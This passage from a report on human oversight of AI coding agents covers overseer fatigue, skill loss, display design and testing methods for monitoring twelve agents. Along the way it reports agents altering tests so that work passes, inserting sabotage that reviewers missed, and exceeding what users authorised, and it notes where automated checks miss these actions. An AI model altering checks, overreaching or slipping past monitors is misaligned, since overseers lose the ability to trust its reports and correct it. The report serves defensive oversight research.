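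Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to agents get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and working through problems. Over time, they become worse at judging the agent's work, and beginners may never develop the skill.

If tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and a company treats those approvals as a sign of quality in training, future models may produce more such summaries. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk but do not measure it.

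They cite studies that found lost skills, weaker critical thinking or overreliance among people who use AI or other automation. They also cite an early study of brain activity, which found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' reports that reviewing agents' work is tedious and leaves them distant from their own code.

This evidence makes skill loss plausible, but most of it concerns using AI rather than overseeing agents. Brain connectivity while writing an essay is also very different from the ability to find an error in a tax calculation. Testing whether overseers lose skill would require a study that follows them for months, repeatedly measures how many errors they catch, and compares them with a group that still does the work by hand.

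Bainbridge's argument also applies more strongly to some tasks than others, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. A developer who could no longer write the invoice code might still compare ten sample invoices with the official tax rates. Skill loss is more dangerous where the check requires the same knowledge as the work, such as judging whether the code will handle untested cases.

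Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. They also doubt that better displays alone will solve the problem, because a display cannot give an overseer more time or restore lost expertise.

They recommend that people regularly alternate between doing the underlying work with AI and without it. They also recommend that several people share long or high-stakes monitoring in shifts, with enforced breaks, and that overseers practise recognising when their attention is failing.

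If a developer needs three hours to do a task by hand that takes 20 minutes with an agent, practicing on one such task every week adds two hours and 40 minutes of work, or about 7% of a 40-hour week. The developer could lose less time by choosing tasks that use the skills needed to check the agent's work. Working out the tax on a complicated sale would be more useful than typing another invoice page. No one knows how much practice is enough, and airline pilots' yearly training is a poor guide because their skills and emergencies are very different.

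Another proposal is to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. An employer can do this with professional monitors, but not with ordinary users, who start the agent because they want the result. A colleague may therefore need to make the most serious decisions.

### Measuring the overseer

A system can also monitor the person overseeing it, as cars already monitor drivers. Since July 2026, EU rules have required every new car to have a system that warns a distracted driver, deletes its data immediately after processing and does not share the data with third parties.

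An eye tracker could estimate how much a reviewer relies on an agent by comparing the time they spend looking at the agent's summary with the time they spend looking at the evidence. Gaze data is better at revealing missed checks than at confirming good ones. If the developer approves a tax change without looking at the new figure, they have not checked it on that screen, but someone can look at a figure for ten seconds while thinking about something else.

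*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory systems that estimate mental load with more than 90% accuracy from body-worn sensors and eye tracking. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. Suppose an overseer is overloaded during 5% of checks, and the system classifies both overloaded and normal checks correctly 90% of the time. In 1,000 checks, it would flag 45 of the 50 overloaded ones and 95 of the others, so only 32% of its flags would be right. That may be good enough for suggesting a break, but it is a poor basis for a reprimand.

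Conklin and colleagues propose estimating load from the surroundings rather than with cameras or wearable sensors. Their example is a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons while watching a security display for nearly 1,000 connected devices. The submarine already records how busy the crew is. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels or three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load.

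The system combines this estimate with the risk of each alert. It can then handle the alert itself and log it, prompt the technician to check the riskiest step, request a full review or, if communications allow, send the case ashore. When load is high, it shows the technician fewer low-value alerts. When the submarine is more exposed to attack, it lowers its threshold for showing alerts, even if the crew is busy.

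An office version could use the number of agents waiting, the length of the queue and the time since the overseer's last break. While a developer deals with a failed payment system, the display could hold back a question about button colours and pause any agent about to change customer data. Pausing is safer than letting the agent decide, if a delay does no harm.

Nobody has tested the submarine system, and the researchers present the link between surroundings and review quality as a hypothesis. They also say that handling more alerts automatically could make the technician complacent, so they would keep every hidden alert for audit, send some to the technician at random and check that the load estimate does not disadvantage particular people.

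Ordinary activity logs offer another measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or for people who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous because reviewers also get faster with experience. The researchers warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever an employer measures. For example, if reviews under 30 seconds count against a developer, they can leave the request open while they answer email.

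EU law limits some of these uses. From December 2027, its rules for high-risk AI will cover systems that monitor employees or evaluate their performance, according to Mondaq. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that emotion recognition at work has been illegal since February 2025, with limited exceptions. The AI Act's introductory text does not count fatigue as an emotion, so detecting tiredness may be lawful even where detecting boredom is not.

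Using the same data for support and discipline is likely to make it less useful for both, because overseers who fear punishment have reason to hide fatigue, refuse breaks and look busy. An employer could let overseers see their own readings, give managers only team totals and use the results to adjust workloads. If an overseer's performance needs a formal review, their record on known errors is fairer evidence than where they looked or how quickly they clicked, provided the review accounts for their workload.

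## A worked example: one person overseeing twelve agents

Suppose the online shop employs a monitor to oversee twelve coding agents. Each agent takes 20 consequential actions an hour, meaning actions that affect something other people or systems rely on, such as deleting files, changing a test or releasing code. Approving all 240 actions would take an hour at 15 seconds each. That is optimistic, because people needed 33 seconds with the clearest approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that speed, approving the same 240 actions would take 132 minutes.

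### The budget

The alternative is to spend most of the time on plans, have an automated check hold the riskiest actions, and look closely at a few of the others. Every figure in this budget is an assumption:

| Task | Number per hour | Time each | Total (min) | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Glance at an agent | 144 | 1 s | 2.4 | Each agent every five minutes |
| Review a plan | 12 | 2 min | 24.0 | One per agent, time guessed |
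| Investigate an alert | 1 | 3 min | 3.0 | 0.4% of 240 actions, time guessed |
| Check a random action | 12 | 1 min | 12.0 | 5% of 240 actions, time guessed |
| Total | | | 41.4 | |

The number of alerts in this example is based on Claude Code's automated check, which blocked 0.4% of safe actions in Anthropic's March test. Consequential actions may trigger more false alarms than the test's ordinary mix. But a figure from the software company Gusto gives a similar result. About 10% of sessions there included a blocked action, according to Anthropic, so if each of the twelve agents ran one session an hour, about one session an hour would include a block.

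Plans take up more than half the budget because people reject them far more often than permission requests. The two minutes also have to cover any departures from the plan since the last review.

The random checks are a poor way to catch rare dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the automated check misses 17% of those, a dangerous action gets through about every 25 hours. A 5% sample would include one of them about every 490 hours. The sample is more useful for measuring common problems. In a 40-hour week, the monitor would check 480 actions. If none of them altered a test, that would suggest that fewer than about 0.6% of all actions do, provided the monitor can recognise an altered test.

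At 20 seconds per switch, switching between the 12 plan reviews, 12 random checks and one alert adds 8.3 minutes, which brings utilisation to 83%. The system can reduce this by choosing one of each agent's 20 actions at random and showing it straight after that agent's plan. The monitor then switches 13 times instead of 25, and the total falls to 45.7 minutes, or 76%. Keeping to 70% would mean overseeing 11 agents instead of 12. However, only the alert arrives at an unpredictable time. If agents can keep working while a plan review waits, the monitor should cope better at 76% than someone handling a queue of approvals at the same utilisation.

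The budget assumes that the developers who set the tasks answer the agents' questions and review the finished code. If the monitor answered one question per agent per hour, at a minute each plus switching time, the total would rise by 16 minutes to more than an hour. Reviewing one finished piece of work per agent, at 150 seconds each, would add 30 minutes. The budget also includes no time for breaks, handovers or recovery from an accident.

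### The screen

The overview has one row per agent, in an order that never changes, so the monitor can learn where each agent is and more easily spot a change in one row. Each row shows the agent's task, its state and how long ago the system last checked it. A one-second glance leaves no time to read, so the monitor must be able to recognise the state by shape and colour. A short list above the rows shows the decisions waiting for the monitor, most urgent first.

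Rows are grey and still while agents work normally, because movement would draw the monitor's attention away from where it is needed. Green would be too reassuring. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and made two deliberate errors in each column of 16 entries. One display showed short text updates in a small window whose colour never changed. A participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". People left an average of 2.32 errors with this display, similar to the 2.51 they left with an ordinary chat window.

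With the full Sidekick display, people left 1.31 errors on average, did no worse at the arithmetic and did not check the agent significantly more often. The Sidekick window turned yellow, orange and then red as failed actions accumulated, and at red the system paused the agent. When people returned to the agent, Sidekick replayed what the agent had done. The experiment can't separate the effects of colour, pausing and replay, and it involved only one agent, which made errors often.

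The monitor's display uses the same colours and pause. A row turns amber when an agent needs a decision, and red, with a short tone, when the system has stopped the agent. The row pulses once and keeps its new colour until the monitor opens it, so someone who was looking elsewhere can still see the change. Each state also has its own shape for people who can't tell the colours apart. If the automated check stops working, the row reads "no reading", because otherwise a broken check would look the same as a well-behaved agent.

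Opening a row shows the plan beside the agent's actions. In the invoice example, the opened row would show "changed tax test (not in plan)", the old and new figures, and the tax rule. For an action on hold, it would show the user's instruction, what the action would change, and whether anyone could undo it. The full trace takes one more click to open, because the monitor rarely has time to read it.

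*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar view for agents that use ordinary applications. It shows the result the user wants beside the application's current state, and lists what must stay unchanged. A separate model checks fresh screenshots before a task counts as complete. The display also labels each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that another action can make up for it, as a correction can for a wrong email. These labels are worth copying. In a study with 37 people, the view made users feel more able to recover from errors. It also increased their trust in the agent, which is a reason for caution because the agent's results were the same as in the comparison.

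Finished tasks, milestones and minor departures from the plan go into an hourly digest, since none needs an immediate decision. The digest also shows how many tests each agent changed and how many of its actions the system blocked, because a gradual rise in either number is hard to notice from single events.

When the automated check flags an action, the system holds it until the monitor decides, and the agent can work on something else in the meantime. A warning alone might not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a warning appeared, 56% accepted the malicious code.

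The system also holds every release to the live shop until the monitor has reviewed any changes to tests. The automated check would not catch these changes, because it skips edits to files inside the project. An agent stops entirely after three flagged actions in a row, because it may have misunderstood its limits.

A few actions, such as sending customer data outside the company, have no approve button, so a monitor who has started to click by reflex cannot approve them. Claude Code has similar rules, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". The monitor can also pause one agent or all twelve with a single click.

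### What happens when the assumptions change

#### Dangerous actions become ten times as common

The assumption that one action in 1,000 is dangerous could easily be wrong. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts. That is fewer than one run in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. However, a monitor for misaligned behaviour may not flag an agent that deletes too much while trying to help.

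The rate can also change quickly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents about 7,500 times in 500 scenarios where they could do more than the user had authorised. Removing an explicit declaration of consent from the task raised the rate of overreach by 12 to 17 percentage points. Within a single agent product, changing the underlying model changed the rate by up to 16 points. The researchers built these scenarios to reveal overreach, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work, but a model update or vaguer instructions could plausibly make dangerous actions much more common.

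If one action in 100 were dangerous, the monitor would get about three alerts an hour, two of them real. Utilisation would rise from 76% to 87%. If each real alert took ten minutes instead of three, there would be 66 minutes of work each hour.

The misses are a bigger problem, because a dangerous action would now get past the check about every two and a half hours. Using only the check's more cautious first stage would catch more of these actions, but it would produce about 20 false alerts an hour, which would take the whole hour to investigate. Restricting what the agents can reach would be better, for example by giving them a copy of the customer database instead of the live one.

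#### Two alerts arrive at once

If alerts arrive independently at one an hour, about 5% will come while the monitor is still handling the previous one, or roughly two in a 40-hour week. At three an hour, this would happen about every two hours. Real alerts probably cluster more, so the display groups those that seem to have the same cause.

If the alerts are unrelated, both actions stay on hold. The second agent loses a little over three minutes of work on that action, and no harm spreads. The two investigations take nearly seven minutes, including the time to switch between them, so the monitor also misses at least one round of glances. The second alert makes no sound while the first is open, because a tone would interrupt the monitor's thinking without making either decision more urgent.

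Holding an action does not help if the harm has already begun. If an agent is sending wrong invoices, the system should pause it immediately and move it to the top of the list.

#### The overseer has other work

Suppose a developer takes over from the monitor but spends half of each hour writing code. Checking the overview every five minutes now means leaving that code 12 times an hour, which adds four minutes of switching. The twelve agents would need almost 50 minutes of attention, but only 30 are available. At 70% utilisation, the developer could oversee four agents.

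*Calm Agent* (2026) argues that agents working on side tasks should stay in the background and make it clear when they need input, because they compete with a person's main work for the same attention. The developer could follow this advice by waiting for a row to change colour instead of glancing at the display regularly. That would make room for a fifth agent, but the developer would depend entirely on the system to detect when an agent was stuck.

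Waiting for an agent can also break up the main work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), six participants described a second interruption, when they had to leave a side task because the agent had stalled or needed input. People who used Sidecar, a tool that kept them involved in the main task while the agent worked, felt their attention was less fragmented but found the work more mentally demanding. A developer might therefore find it easier to oversee agents on the project they are already working on, but this would still take attention.

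### Testing the display before deployment

The test should measure whether people catch errors with the display that they would miss without it. One group would use the display, and the other would oversee the same twelve agents in ordinary terminal windows. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who sometimes has seven such windows open. These windows do not show how far each agent has got or how a decision in one affects the others. Both groups should have the same automated check, because otherwise the display would get credit for errors the check stopped.

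Recorded agent sessions would let both groups see the same events, which is why Yang and colleagues used replays. A recording doesn't change when someone intervenes, so each segment should end once the overseer has stopped the agent or it is too late to stop it.

#### Which errors to plant

Real incidents are a good source of planted errors. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates destructive incidents and pairs them with controls, which are similar situations without the hazard. The display test would use the incidents to measure detection and the controls to measure false alarms.

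The researchers ran ten of the incidents with Codex and Claude Code. Both agents repeated one deletion, involving placeholder files, in every session, but they caused no harm in 54 sessions of the other nine incidents. Recreating a hazard therefore does not guarantee that an agent will make the mistake, which is another reason to use recordings.

Neither agent detected hazards that passed the user's own check, and the altered tax test is an error of this kind. About half of the planted errors should therefore pass the obvious check and trigger no alert, because if every planted error turned a row red, the test would measure only how people respond to red rows.

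The rewards and penalties should resemble those of the job. Chang and colleagues deducted 12 points for each wrong spreadsheet entry because people in pilot studies had overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller. Too large a penalty would make the display look better than it is.

#### How many errors to plant

To compare two detection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

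planted errors. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For 80% and 60%, *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80 per group and 160 in total. If the rate without the display were already known to be 60%, about 42 errors with the display would be enough.

These numbers are right only if each error gives independent information, but one person's results will tend to be alike because some people are more careful than others. If each person sees eight errors and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises by 70%, to 136 errors per group. That takes 17 people in each group, or 34 in total. Each person would need to work for four hours at two planted errors an hour.

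To measure any decline over time, the researchers should place the errors at random moments and compare detection and false alarms across hours. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, everyone would see errors both early and late, so the researchers could separate fatigue from differences between people. But each hour would contain only 34 errors per group, enough to reliably detect a fall in detection from 80% to about 50%, but not a much smaller one. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take more than twice as many people.

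The researchers should measure time to act from the harmful action, or the agent's request to take it, until the overseer stops the agent. They should record separately when the overseer opened the row and when they decided, because noticing late and deciding slowly need different remedies. They should also report the share of errors that overseers stopped while the damage was still reversible. An average time to act would be misleading because it leaves out the errors that nobody caught.

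### How current consoles compare

Several companies and research groups already offer one screen for overseeing many agents. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a list of Claude Code sessions grouped by state, with sessions that need the user's attention near the top. Each row has a one-line summary, and a small panel shows the latest question and how long the agent has waited for an answer. According to an earlier version of the documentation, *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, users could answer permission requests from this panel. They now have to open the session, which takes longer but shows them more context.

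Agent view uses yellow for sessions that need input and red for those that failed, much like the twelve-agent design. But it animates the icons of working agents, so the icons that need the least attention move the most. Rows also move between groups when a session's state changes. This puts urgent sessions where users will look first, but makes it harder to learn where each agent is. We don't know which arrangement helps people catch more errors.

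GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) also promises status at a glance and a way to redirect an agent during a run. GitHub's *Introducing the Agents tab in your repository* (2026) announces logs that group similar actions to reduce noise. The altered test could end up in such a group, so the twelve-agent design marks changes to tests separately.

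In the research display by Long and colleagues, when an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to inspect the result. The card moves to "Done" only when the developer confirms it. This keeps the agent's claim separate from the person's decision, although the developer can still confirm without looking. Some participants felt that they knew the work less well because the display tracked progress for them, and one described "not thinking as hard".

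None of these descriptions mentions planted errors or random checks of routine actions. The consoles mainly help users keep agents busy and answer them promptly. In Agent view, the number of a proposed code change turns green when its automatic checks have passed and no review is blocking it. The documentation tells users to review and merge the change then. The number of the invoice agent's change would also turn green, despite the altered test.
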